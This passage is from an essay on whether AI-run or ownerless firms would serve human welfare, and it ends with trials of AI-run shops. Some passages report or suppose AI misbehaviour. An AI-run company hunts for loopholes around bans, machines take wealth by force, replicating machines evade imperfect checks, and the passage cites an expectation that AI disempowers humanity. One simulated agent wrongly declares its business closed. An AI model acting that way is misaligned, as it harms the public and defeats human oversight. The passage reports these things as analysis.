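Prices also guide improvements. If another engineer finds a way to make a car from an engine and only 2 units of ore, the new method costs 8 at the old prices and earns a profit of 2. Other firms copy it and compete for the ore until its price reaches 2.5 and the profit disappears. The old method now costs 12.5 a car and loses money. The economy makes 25 cars instead of 20, even though every manager was only pursuing profit. This argument is the strongest form of the view, and it works equally well with AI managers.

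It also makes the ownership of firms look less important than one might expect. Because every process in use breaks even, an ownerless car maker in this economy would have no profit to keep. The full 200 that people pay for the original 20 cars goes to whoever owns the 100 units of ore. Without wages, that is also people's only possible source of income, unless somebody gives them money. So people can buy the cars if they own the ore, but if an ownerless firm owns it, they can't pay the price of 10 that the calculation started from.

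McAllester's result has limits even if people have money. It covers an economy at a single moment, with fixed technology and processes that scale up in proportion. It also tests only small changes, so a plan can pass the test even when a very different plan would be better. In practice, he expects an automated procedure to keep adjusting production as prices and technology change, and he worries that it might stop pursuing the intended goal.

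He doesn't describe how that could happen, but the example suggests one way. Suppose people would pay 15 each if there were only 15 cars. Under the correct rule, the system values each extra car at its current price and keeps making cars while there is ore. If it were given the almost identical-sounding goal of maximising total sales revenue, it would make 15 cars and collect 225 rather than make 20 and collect 200. People would get five fewer cars, and a quarter of the ore would go unused.

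### A buyer with its own money

A more basic problem appears when somebody does want the robots. If a machine buyer, such as an AI-run firm with its own bank account, offers 7 for each robot, and a robot takes 3 units of ore in all, then each unit of ore is worth 2.33 to a robot maker and 2 to a car maker. If the prices of cars and robots stay fixed, the robot makers get all the ore.

| | Only people buy | A machine buyer pays 7 for a robot |
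|---|---|---|
| Price of ore | 2 | 2.33 |
| Price of an engine | 4 | 4.67 |
| Profit on a car | 0 | −1.67 |
| Profit on a robot | −6 | 0 |
| Output | 20 cars | 33 robots |

Any offer above 6 would have the same effect. Kantorovich's conditions hold in both columns, since every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. But a planner who counted only human purchases, as McAllester intends, would go on making 20 cars. The planner's output and the market's are the same only while people are the only final buyers, because no one can tell from a market price who is paying it.

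In reality, people would pay more for cars as they became scarce. Suppose that people spend 200 on cars whatever the price, and the machine buyer spends 100 on robots. Competition then raises the price of ore to 3. People get about 13 cars at 15 each, and the machine buyer gets about 11 robots at 9 each. Two thirds of the ore goes into cars, which matches people's share of the spending.

The first welfare theorem doesn't guarantee that production serves human wants. If the machine buyer counts as a consumer, using ore for cars instead of robots would make it worse off, so the outcome is already Pareto optimal. The theorem shows that markets serve whoever has purchasing power, which may not be people.

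Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that machines begin with no money and must first get it from people, so a machine's spending is evidence that it has already been useful to somebody. Perhaps the machine buyer earned its 100 by designing a better engine. People paid for the design because it was worth more to them than the money, so the robots were in effect what they gave up for something they wanted. The money the machine buyer spends on robots ends up with the owners of the ore. If those owners are people, the machine must do something else for them before it can buy any more.

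The reply works as long as people sell the ore and keep the mine. If they sell the mine itself, the buyer gets all later income from the ore, and the sellers have only one large payment to spend. This could happen even if every sale were voluntary and fairly priced. After the first trade, a machine could also earn money from other machines, so the money it later spends might not come from serving people.

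Korinek (2018) concluded in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, a set of conference slides, that an economy run by machines for machines was possible. Standard economics treats people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. He proposed treating both as entities that use goods to maintain themselves, improve or multiply. He also listed several ways in which machines might come to control resources. They could start with an endowment, or accumulate wealth within the ordinary system of property rights by being more productive or more patient than people. Outside that system, they could use superior intelligence to extract wealth, or take it by force. None of this requires machines to be conscious.

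In Korinek's model, productive machines can be good for people because they increase what is available to everyone. The danger is that people and machines have to compete for resources that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. In the example, that resource is ore. So the reply about money shows that machines probably have to be useful to people at first, but it is much less convincing about what happens after they have bought the scarce resources.

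### Accidents, drift and endowments

Alexander allowed for three exceptions to his argument, and the first was that a loop could form by accident. His example was two bidding algorithms that pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. That loop involved only prices. It didn't require anyone to print more books, and a price that nobody pays doesn't divert any ore, so an accidental loop in production would be more serious.

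*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own all the firms and the electricity, and decide how much electricity each machine gets. Each machine uses some of its output to make copies of itself and the rest to make goods for people. The ideal machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself. Occasionally, a small software error produces a machine that makes slightly more than one, and its copies inherit the error.

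If buyers can tell exactly what every machine will do, the first welfare theorem holds and prices can solve the problem. Machines that copy themselves too much can sell for nothing, so it doesn't pay to give them the electricity they would need to multiply, and they disappear. But Ely and Szentes proved that if buyers see only an imprecise measure of how many copies a machine has made, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing. Making the measure more precise doesn't change this result unless the measure becomes perfect.

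Suppose, for example, that the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies in either direction, that the probability of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at 0.1, and that buyers destroy a machine's copies whenever it gives a suspicious reading. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gives a suspicious reading 12.5 percent of the time, so an average of 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, of its copies survive, and the line dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives a suspicious reading only 0.5 percent of the time, so an average of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, survive, and the line grows. As the software error gets smaller, the chance of catching it falls faster than the advantage it provides.

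The result counts against the idea that people are safe as long as they own the firms. In the stable equilibrium, people still own every firm and all the electricity, but what they own is worthless because machines and electricity have a price of zero. Hadfield and Koh call this a "stark failure of the first welfare theorem."

However, the proof concerns where the economy ends up, and getting there could take a very long time. In the example, the faulty machines would need about 140 generations to double in number. If the measure were never wrong by more than 0.001 copies, even the fastest-spreading error would take more than a million generations to double, although further errors could speed this up. People would have plenty of time to notice consumption falling. They could also compare each new machine's software with the original, which would reveal a copying error even if nobody understood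 what the software did. This would be harder if each generation of AI designed the next, because there would be no original for comparison. Ely and Szentes therefore make Alexander's accident more plausible, but they don't show that it is likely soon.

His second exception was drift. If a hundred layers of firms separate a mining company from the people it ultimately serves, and each layer slightly misunderstands what the next one wants, the mining company could end up doing something quite useless. He gave the possible example of plans to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, where traders could exploit price differences a fraction of a second sooner, and said he wasn't sure which human need that served.

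*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier 2026) gives a way to add up such drift. When a person delegates a decision to an AI system, which delegates it to another, and so on, the final system's goals differ from the person's by the sum of the differences at each step. If each of a hundred steps shifts the goal by 1 point, the total is 100 when all the shifts are in the same direction, but typically about 10 when their directions are random, because most of them cancel out. Hadfield and Koh make a similar point about AI systems that shop for people. In a large market, prices stay accurate if the systems' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but may stop reflecting what people want if the systems share a bias. Copies of one AI model would probably share their biases, so drift could be worse among AI-run firms than among firms with many different human managers.

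Prices correct some drift, though. If an engine maker in the ore economy started making engines that didn't fit the cars, it would lose 4 on each one and soon have to stop. Drift can persist only where the customer can't detect it or doesn't mind, or where it is profitable in itself, as with the trading platforms. That probably covers a good deal of a modern economy, but prices would still keep error from building up unchecked through a hundred layers.

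The third exception was an entity that people deliberately create and fund. Alexander's example was an automated charity that supports research in mathematics. If people's preferences guided 99.9 percent of spending and the charity's guided 0.1 percent, he thought, the economy would still serve people almost entirely, because such entities have power only in proportion to their money. The ore example is consistent with this, since 0.1 percent of the spending would buy a tenth of a unit of ore, enough for a fiftieth of a car. But the charity's share could increase, because a charity that spent little and reinvested the rest might grow its wealth faster than the people around it.

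### Who counts as a consumer

Whether the machine buyer's robots are a waste depends on whether the buyer can benefit from them. The question doesn't arise in most versions of the first welfare theorem because, as Perrier points out, they assume that people make choices and have welfare, and that everything else is an instrument. AI systems that make choices for themselves or for people don't fit this division.

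Perrier replaces it with four categories. A tool does what its technology and instructions determine, and it has no welfare. A delegate makes choices for someone else but has no welfare that counts. An agent has welfare because it makes its own decisions in the economy. A welfare subject has welfare for some other reason, such as being conscious. People always count, but an AI system counts only if it has been put in one of the last two categories before trading starts. A system can therefore negotiate very well without its satisfaction counting.

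Perrier then proves a new version of the theorem. A competitive equilibrium is efficient for everyone who counts if several conditions hold in addition to the usual ones. Delegates must serve the people they act for, or prices must include the cost of any gap between what the delegates do and what those people want. Nobody may manipulate other people's beliefs or preferences unless they pay for the effect or some institution controls it. Buyers must be able to check what they are getting and who is liable for it. If all AI systems are tools, everyone's rights are fixed and checking is perfect, this version reduces to the ordinary first welfare theorem.

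The condition on delegates comes with an estimate of the possible damage. Suppose an AI shopping agent rates every basket of goods to within 5 points of its true value to the owner. It could rate both the best basket, worth 100, and another worth 90 at 95, so it might buy the wrong one and lose the owner 10 points. Perrier shows that the loss can never be more than twice the agent's largest error, as long as the owner's and the agent's ratings use the same scale. A small misunderstanding by one shopping agent therefore does limited harm, though the limit doesn't account for many agents moving prices together.

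If the conditions fail, the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, though the outcome may still be efficient. Perrier doesn't claim that any existing AI system is conscious, or say how to decide which systems should count. A companion paper with the same main title, *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), adds that this decision may be difficult even in principle, because an AI system might hold several sets of preferences at once and switch between them.

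An ownerless firm that buys robots for itself is hard to place in this scheme. It isn't a tool if it chooses freely, and it can't be a delegate, because every delegate acts for somebody whose welfare counts. Perrier allows modellers to treat some AI systems as part of production, but a producer that spent its earnings on robots it couldn't use or sell would not be maximising profit, so the theorem wouldn't apply. The only option left is to call the firm an agent, but then its purchases would count like a person's, and an economy that turned all its ore into robots and left people without cars could qualify as efficient.

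## The view that firms pursue money, not welfare

A firm's profit can grow while people's lives get worse, even if every owner and customer is human. People who stress this point tend to see AI-run firms as a new form of an existing problem.

### Four gaps between profit and welfare

The first gap comes from externalities, such as the battery plant's pollution of the river. Suppose the plant can make $10 million a year by dumping its solvent, or $8 million by treating it first, and the dumping costs the fishermen $5 million a year. Dumping earns the owners an extra $2 million but leaves everyone, taken together, $3 million worse off. The customers have no complaint, because they get good batteries and most of them live far from the river.

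Market power causes a different kind of loss. Suppose one company makes the only good water filter, which costs $20 to produce, and five households would pay up to $100, $90, $70, $50 and $30 for one. If the company has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most money at $70, selling three filters for a profit of $150. The other two households go without, although they would pay $30 and $10 more than a filter costs to make. If rivals could enter the market, they would push the price down towards $20 and all five households would buy.

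An AI-run seller might know its customers well enough to charge each household the most it would pay. It would then sell all five filters and earn $240. An economist would call this efficient because nobody would go without, but the households would be no better off than if filters didn't exist. If the firm had human owners, the $240 would at least go to some people, whereas an ownerless firm would keep it.

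Sellers can also change what people want. Suppose a phone game costs $2 a month to run, and a player who thought about it calmly would value it at $6 a month. At a price of $5, the company makes $3 and the player gains $1. The company then spends another $1 a month on features that make the game hard to put down, and the player's spending rises to $12. The company now makes $9 a month and the player loses $6. Yet each payment was voluntary, and an economist who inferred the game's value from spending would conclude that it had improved.

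*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of error through a social media business. A user wants meaningful connection, which the recommendation software records as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the stock market as quarterly revenue. These measures leave out much of what the user cared about. The paper argues that a record of choices can't distinguish a considered value from an addiction, because both appear as choices. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* adds that an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants it helped create.

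The fourth gap comes from unequal wealth. Suppose a pharmacy has one dose of an antibiotic left. A woman who has $1,000 needs it for a dangerous infection and offers $200. A man who has $1 million wants to keep it in his suitcase in case he gets sick, and offers $500. The pharmacy makes more by selling to the man, but the woman offered 20% of her wealth, 400 times the share he offered. Unequal wealth can also affect which medicines get developed. Suppose 1,000 rich patients would each pay $500 for one treatment, and 20,000 poor patients would each pay $20 for another. If both cost the same to develop and make, a company that can develop only one will choose the first.

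Unlike pollution, monopoly and manipulation, the sale of the antibiotic breaks no assumption of the first welfare theorem, and it can be Pareto optimal, like the landowner's champagne. This gap between money and welfare is therefore the hardest to blame on market failure. It could also become much wider if people lost their wages to AI.

### What a firm should maximise

*A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970), an essay for the *New York Times Magazine*, is the best-known defence of profit. The economist Milton Friedman argued that an executive is an employee of the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". If an executive cuts pollution by more than the law requires and more than is good for the company, the money comes from the owners if profits fall, from customers if prices rise, and from workers if wages fall. The executive is in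 effect taxing these people and deciding how to spend the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do either.

Friedman also doubted that executives would spend the money well. Knowing how to run a company doesn't make an executive an expert on inflation, for instance, and holding down his company's prices might only cause shortages. Owners, customers and workers who care about a cause can give to it themselves, and governments can make rules. But he did want companies to compete openly, without deception or fraud. That would forbid some kinds of monopoly and manipulation, but the battery plant could still dump any solvent that law and custom allowed.

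Most of this argument depends on there being owners. If an ownerless battery company spends $2 million a year on treating its solvent without changing its prices or wages, it isn't spending any shareholder's money, and it has no owner for whose sake it should prefer the profit. Friedman's doubts about competence and legitimacy remain, because nobody elected the software either, and it might misjudge what the river needs. But those doubts are reasons to limit what the company does with its surplus, not reasons to maximize the surplus.

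Friedman allowed for corporations with goals other than profit. People might set up a hospital or a school, and its manager would be responsible to them for providing the services they intended. An ownerless firm could have such a purpose if its founders had given it one. The Personless Corporation began as an ordinary widget business, so it would have only an old instruction to make money for shareholders who no longer exist.

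In *Value Maximisation, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the economist Michael Jensen defended profit for a different reason, arguing that it is logically impossible to maximise more than one thing at a time. Suppose the battery company tells a plant manager to raise profits, wages and the quality of the river. If a new filter would clean the river but leave less money for wages, she can't tell from those orders whether to buy it, and she can defend either choice as a success.

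Jensen's solution was for each firm to maximise its total market value. He held that this maximises social welfare, provided there are no externalities or monopolies and every good has a price. In a 2002 version of the article, *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, he called his approach "enlightened value maximization". Under this approach, a company should pay attention to its workers, customers and neighbours, but when their interests conflict, it should choose whatever adds most to its long-run value.

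The case for a single objective seems sound, and it may be even stronger for software than for people, who can get by with vague orders. But a single objective can include more than profit. The battery company could maximise its profit minus the damage it does. Treating the solvent would then score 8 and dumping it would score 5, so the manager would know to treat it. People would have to agree on how to measure the damage and how much weight to give it, which is difficult but not logically impossible.

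Jensen's own measure is also harder to use without shareholders, because there is no share price for managers to raise. The firm could accumulate as much cash as possible instead, but that is a poor substitute. Shareholders want money because they can spend it on things they value, and cash that a firm hoards indefinitely is never spent on anything.

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree with Friedman that a company should serve its shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money. People buy electric cars and fair trade coffee partly for moral reasons. Hart and Zingales ask why someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution wouldn't want a company she partly owns to do the same.

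Friedman answered that the company should make the money and let the shareholder spend it on good causes. That works for charity, because a shareholder can write a cheque as easily as the company can, but it works badly when the company can prevent a harm more cheaply than anyone can undo it. Hart and Zingales cite Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, which gunmen have used in mass killings. A shareholder who objects could spend her dividends on gun control, but it might be more effective for Walmart not to sell the magazines.

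Their model gives each shareholder a number, λ, for how heavily she weighs damage to other people against her own profit. A shareholder with a λ of 0 ignores the damage, and one with a λ of 1 counts it in full. She votes for the clean option if:

- λ > (profit from the dirty option − profit from the clean option) / damage

For the battery plant, this is (10 − 8) / 5, or 0.4. Shareholders who count a dollar of the fishermen's losses as worth more than 40 cents of profit will vote to treat the solvent. In the model, the same people would still buy shares in a plant that was already dumping, because they feel responsible only for what they help to decide. A vote can therefore reveal moral views that the share price doesn't. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* adds that a vote would ease Friedman's worry about managers indulging themselves, since the shareholders would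 have agreed on the social goal.

An ownerless firm has nobody to hold such a vote, so its designers alone determine how much weight it gives the damage. If they left that weight at zero, the firm will dump the solvent whenever doing so is profitable. A circle of firms that own one another is almost as bad, because people with a tenth of the shares would lose any vote in which the AI managements wanted the money.

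Other people could vote instead of shareholders, but they would have their own biases. The fishermen bear all the damage and get none of the profit, so they would vote for treatment even if it cost the plant $7 million a year to save them $5 million. Shareholders who care about the river have reason to weigh both the profit and the damage, which is probably the best argument for letting them decide.

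### When the people leave

A human manager might refuse to dump the solvent, and a worker might tell a newspaper about it. Neither is very reliable, but together they stop some profitable harm. In the Slate Star Codex post, Alexander pointed out that companies already do many things that raise shareholder value at other people's expense, including using slave labour, paying for biased science and suing their critics. He wrote that we want a company to make money without behaving unethically or harming bystanders, which is much harder to measure than making money. So we give it the simple goal and try to add the rest through regulation.

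Alexander thought that telling a very intelligent company to obey the law would work badly. Suppose such a company can make money by paving over the Amazon, and its programmers have told it to obey local laws. If Brazil bans the paving, the company still has the same goal and now has a reason to look for a way around the ban. Alexander drew on an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who doubted that AI systems could be controlled by combining goals with prohibitions. Alexander concluded that a clever enough company will always find a loophole.

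"Always" is too strong, because a legislature can use AI to look for loopholes before it passes a law, and some prohibitions leave little room for evasion. But a weaker version of the argument doesn't require superintelligence. Suppose a ban on dumping costs the battery plant $2 million a year, and a team of lawyers and engineers would charge $3 million a year to find legal ways around it and keep them working. The plant will obey the ban. If AI can do the same job for $50,000, the plant will pay for it, even though neither the ban nor the plant's goal has changed. The plant might then start evaporating the solvent into the air or selling it to a contractor in a country with weaker rules.

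A company that cared about the river for its own sake would have no reason to look for such tricks. But giving a company that goal is an instance of the general problem of making AI systems want what people want, and Alexander thought it would be very bad if regulating companies depended on solving that problem. Even a goal that mentions people can go wrong. He noted that an instruction to maximise shareholder value doesn't require the company to keep its shareholders alive.

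However, human managers cause plenty of harm that software might avoid. An AI chief executive has no use for personal luxuries. Alexander expected automated investment funds to have an advantage over hedge funds, whose managers get very rich by taking some of the money for themselves. Hart and Zingales accept that managers told to consider ethics might use it as an excuse to serve their own interests. This should also be less of a problem with an AI manager, which has no personal life.

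Who benefits from this honesty depends on who owns the firm. If a human-owned fund stops losing $1 million a year to its managers, its investors are $1 million a year better off, whereas an ownerless fund would only grow by that amount. A manager who pursues profit more faithfully will also be more willing to pollute a river for it. Some human managers pass up profits that would harm others because they are lazy, squeamish or afraid of what the neighbours will think, and the public is better off as a result.

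Better records are a more solid advantage. Investigators who suspect a human manager of deliberately polluting a river have to piece together her intentions from emails and memories. An AI-run plant could log every decision along with the instructions behind it. Investigators could also rerun the software with one fact changed, such as the size of the fine, to see whether it would still dump the waste, a test no court can run on a person. But written instructions don't fully determine how a trained AI system behaves, so investigators might find an order to obey the law and still not know what the system would do when obeying was inconvenient.

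Somebody also has to read the records. If a plant's software makes a million decisions a day and an inspector can check 200, she sees 0.02 percent of the decisions.

### More output, less use

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around the inspector's problem. They expect the cost of doing a task with AI to fall quickly, while the cost of having a person check the result falls much more slowly, because experts have limited time and take years to train. Unchecked work can look fine but fail to do what people wanted. Their examples include software that passes every test but has a hidden security flaw, and a tutoring program that pleases students by giving them the answers.

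They measure the waste this causes as follows:

- waste = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share of work that people can verify) × total AI work

Alignment here is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the systems' behaviour matches human intent. Suppose it is 0.8, AI systems do 100 units of work, and people can verify 60 of them. The waste is 0.2 × 0.4 × 100, or 8 units. If AI work triples to 300 units while people can still verify only 60, the verified share falls to 0.2 and the waste rises to 0.2 × 0.8 × 300, or 48 units.

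In the model, this waste uses up resources that would otherwise go to consumption or investment. The economy's stock of capital grows each year by its output, minus what people consume, minus the waste, minus what wears out:

| | Before | After AI work triples |
|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 130 |
| Human consumption | 70 | 70 |
| Waste | 8 | 48 |
| Capital that wears out | 20 | 20 |
| Change in capital | +2 | −8 |

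In this example, output has risen by 30 percent while the economy has started to consume its own capital. Catalini and colleagues call the extreme case a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows explosively while people have fewer and fewer things that work. They expect it to end in a sudden shock, when the hidden faults all appear at once.

Firms would let this happen because they don't pay for most of the damage. Suppose that checking a piece of work costs $30 and prevents, on average, $100 of harm. If the firm would pay for only a fifth of that harm, checking saves it only $20, so it doesn't check. Having AI systems check one another instead would make more work look verified without making it much safer, because systems built in similar ways tend to miss the same errors.

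The model is more useful for explaining how a hollow economy might arise than for predicting one. Its equations assume that each unit of bad AI work uses up exactly one unit of output, whereas real mistakes range from harmless to ruinous. The outcome also depends heavily on alignment. If it were 0.98 instead of 0.8, the waste after the tripling would be 4.8 units and the capital stock would still be growing. Catalini and colleagues also describe an alternative, an "Augmented Economy", in which better monitoring tools, training and liability rules allow checking to keep pace.

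They also recognise that "waste" is partly a moral judgement. Their measure of total welfare includes a weight for whatever the AI systems get from the resources they use. If the weight is 0, the systems are parasites, and if it is 1, they are humanity's successors and their consumption counts.

Some economic activity does people little good even when it works as intended. Edelman and colleagues distinguish activity that is detached from people, such as financial speculation in which one side gains only what the other loses, from activity that is antagonistic to them, such as selling addictive products. Suppose two trading firms each spend $10 million on faster computers, and one then wins $30 million from the other. The winner makes a profit of $20 million, but together the firms are $20 million poorer.

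Edelman and colleagues argue that companies and governments have so far had to limit such activity because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Countries that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and have often neglected them, and firms staffed mainly by AI could have a similar effect. The comparison is suggestive, but oil states have rulers who can choose to share the money, while an ownerless firm may have nobody who can. Edelman and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, taxing both kinds of activity more heavily.

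O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the problem is the economy's overall goal. They belong to the post-growth school, whose members want rich countries to stop pursuing GDP growth and aim instead to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. They write that markets respond to people's ability to pay and to wants that advertising has shaped. They see little hope that AI systems developed within such an economy will be aligned with human wellbeing if the economy itself isn't.

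Their claim that developing advanced AI in a growth-oriented economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth is unconvincing, because a battery company's software would pursue the company's profit and might be indifferent to GDP. Their main remedy is more interesting. They want AI to satisfice, which means reaching an adequate level of several things at once without pushing any of them to the extreme. A battery company that had to earn at least $7 million and keep the river healthy would treat its solvent, make $8 million, and have no reason to look for loopholes worth another $2 million.

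Satisficing avoids Jensen's objection as long as the company can reach every threshold. If treating the solvent left it with only $6 million, it would need some way of choosing between the treatment and its profit threshold. O'Neill and colleagues would also cap the total energy or materials that an economy may use, so that gains in efficiency didn't lead to more production. A cap doesn't depend on any company's goals, although a profit-seeking company would look for ways around it, as it would with any other prohibition.

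### When profit is a good guide

Economists usually reply that the solution is to correct the prices and leave the firms alone. If the battery plant had to pay $5 million a year for the damage from its solvent, dumping would earn it $5 million and treatment $8 million. The plant would then treat the solvent whether its manager was honest, dishonest or a computer program. Competition from other filter makers would end the monopoly. And if the sick woman had enough money to offer $600 for the antibiotic, the pharmacy would sell it to her instead of the man, still out of self-interest.

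The strongest support for this reply comes from markets where buyers can judge quality for themselves. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to become popular were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, whose output people can check in seconds. Someone who asks for a picture of a horse can see immediately if it has five legs. Profit is a fairly good guide in these markets, because a company that keeps disappointing its customers loses them.

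It also helps if the firm that makes a mistake bears the loss. Catalini and colleagues list two events from 2021 among their early warnings of a hollow economy. One is the collapse of Zillow Offers, a house-buying business whose pricing algorithm consistently overvalued property. The other is the failure of the Texas power grid, which they blame partly on a market that rewarded cheap electricity and put no proper price on reliability. The two cases seem to differ in who bore the loss. Zillow lost money on its own mistakes and closed the business. In Texas, much of the harm fell on people who lost power, and the market had given suppliers too little reason to prevent it.

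Prices can also understate a good's benefits. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* notes that the price of an abundant digital good may fall almost to zero even when its benefits are immense. A profit-seeking firm might therefore lose its incentive to provide free medical advice just as that advice became most useful.

Manipulation is harder to correct with a tax than pollution is. A regulator can measure solvent in a river, but a player manipulated into spending $12 on a game looks much like a satisfied customer. To set the right tax, someone would have to decide what the game was worth to him, and the company would have reason to dispute the answer.

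Hart and Zingales argue in *The New Corporate Governance* that shareholders care about more than money. They report a dramatic increase in shareholders' involvement in environmental and social questions, including cases where shareholders press companies to do things that may lower the share price. This evidence supports their claim, and a firm without owners would never face such pressure from shareholders.

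Correct prices also require a government willing to set them. Friedman was content to leave such matters to politics, but Hart and Zingales are less confident in the political process, and Alexander listed capturing regulators among the things companies already do for profit. The battery plant gains $2 million a year as long as dumping is free, so it could spend $1.9 million a year lobbying against the charge and still be better off.

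## What trials of AI-run businesses have shown

All three views assume software can run a firm well. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that future AI will do it better than any human.

A founder such as Jeff Bezos decides whom to hire, what to approve and what to tell investors far more skillfully than most people could. Human brains show that such skill is physically possible, so Byrnes sees no reason why a machine couldn't have it too. A machine could also think faster, as if a chief executive had 240 hours a day to study the business. But his argument holds even if AI only equals the best founders. Such people are scarce, whereas the owner of equally good software could run a copy on every available chip and spend the profits on more chips until AI-run firms filled every niche.

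Byrnes argues that AIs could form the personal relationships business depends on, since users were upset when OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o, a model he considers forgetful and rather stupid. An AI that needed a body could hire someone to carry a camera and follow instructions whispered in their ear. Laws against AI founders would be easy to evade, because a human frontman could sign the papers. Even if most entrepreneurs preferred to stay in charge and ask AI only for advice, one who didn't would be enough. Byrnes imagines that person creating "Everything, Inc.", a conglomerate whose AI systems start tens of thousands of businesses and reinvest the proceeds.

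Everything, Inc. has a human owner, who becomes a quadrillionaire, so the argument leads to AI-run firms but not to ownerless ones. Byrnes doesn't expect even this outcome, because he thinks that either a permanent worldwide ban will stop AI research first or, much more probably, AI will exterminate or disempower humanity and then have no use for companies. He also thinks that people will always be better at founding companies than large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, but that a more powerful kind of AI will overtake people, so failures by today's models can't refute him.

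His argument requires each copy to earn more than it costs. Suppose an AI-run firm spends $100,000 a year, including its computing, and takes in $150,000. If it reinvests everything and the copies don't take one another's customers, one firm becomes about 58 in ten years. If it takes in only $90,000, copying it increases the losses. Since 2025, experimenters have been testing on a small scale whether AI-run businesses can earn more than they cost.

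### Shops in offices

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a month in 2025 when the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, helped run the trial. The instructions told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, that it owned the machine, that its task was to "generate profits", and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set prices, kept notes and chatted with customers.

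Claudius was good at finding suppliers but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get it free. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

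A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a longer phase with newer models and better tools, including a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Weeks with losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, which was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. This is some evidence that Fama and Jensen's separation of managers from the people who check them does little when one model fills both positions.

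The profits in the second phase are still the best evidence that an AI agent can run a small real business with help. But Anthropic doesn't report the computing costs, so it isn't clear whether the profits covered them. Results elsewhere were worse. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office vending machines with more than $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, a Claude agent at the Wall Street Journal began with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

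### A simulated year

Simulations let experimenters repeat a year of business cheaply and compare models under the same conditions. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run in an early simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), the agent tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived. It treated the problem as a system failure, sent urgent emails to a support team that didn't exist, and declared the business closed after about 18 simulated days. When the daily fees continued, it complained about unauthorised charges.

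Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500 to run a vending machine for one simulated year. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. As of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, at $15,515.

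Computing would use up little of that money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the cost of three of the models:

| Model | Average final balance | Computing for the year | Gain after computing and the initial $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

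Models have improved rapidly overall, and the best now keep a simulated business going for a whole year. But newer models don't always earn more. The older Claude Opus 5, for example, averaged $11,182.

Skilled people could probably do much better. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, or about four times what Astra earned. The best score has risen by an average of $822 a month. At that rate it would reach $63,000 in almost five years, though the increase may not stay steady.

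The money in these tests is simulated, and so are the customers, who respond to the price and the weather. A real customer, such as an office worker, may also spend an afternoon persuading the agent to give him a tungsten cube. *AutoVend* (2026) lists similar tests by other groups, who simulate online stores and a supermarket, and notes that it is hard to tell from the final balance alone why an agent succeeded or failed.

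### Real rent and real customers

In spring 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, in charge. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a corporate credit card. If the rent comes out of the $100,000, it would use up that money in a little over 13 months.

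The goal was to turn a profit. Luna predicted it would do so within three months, but the founders called this unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired two workers, found painters and filled the shelves with candles, games and books. Early sales were $2,000, according to *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*. By then or soon afterwards, the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article.

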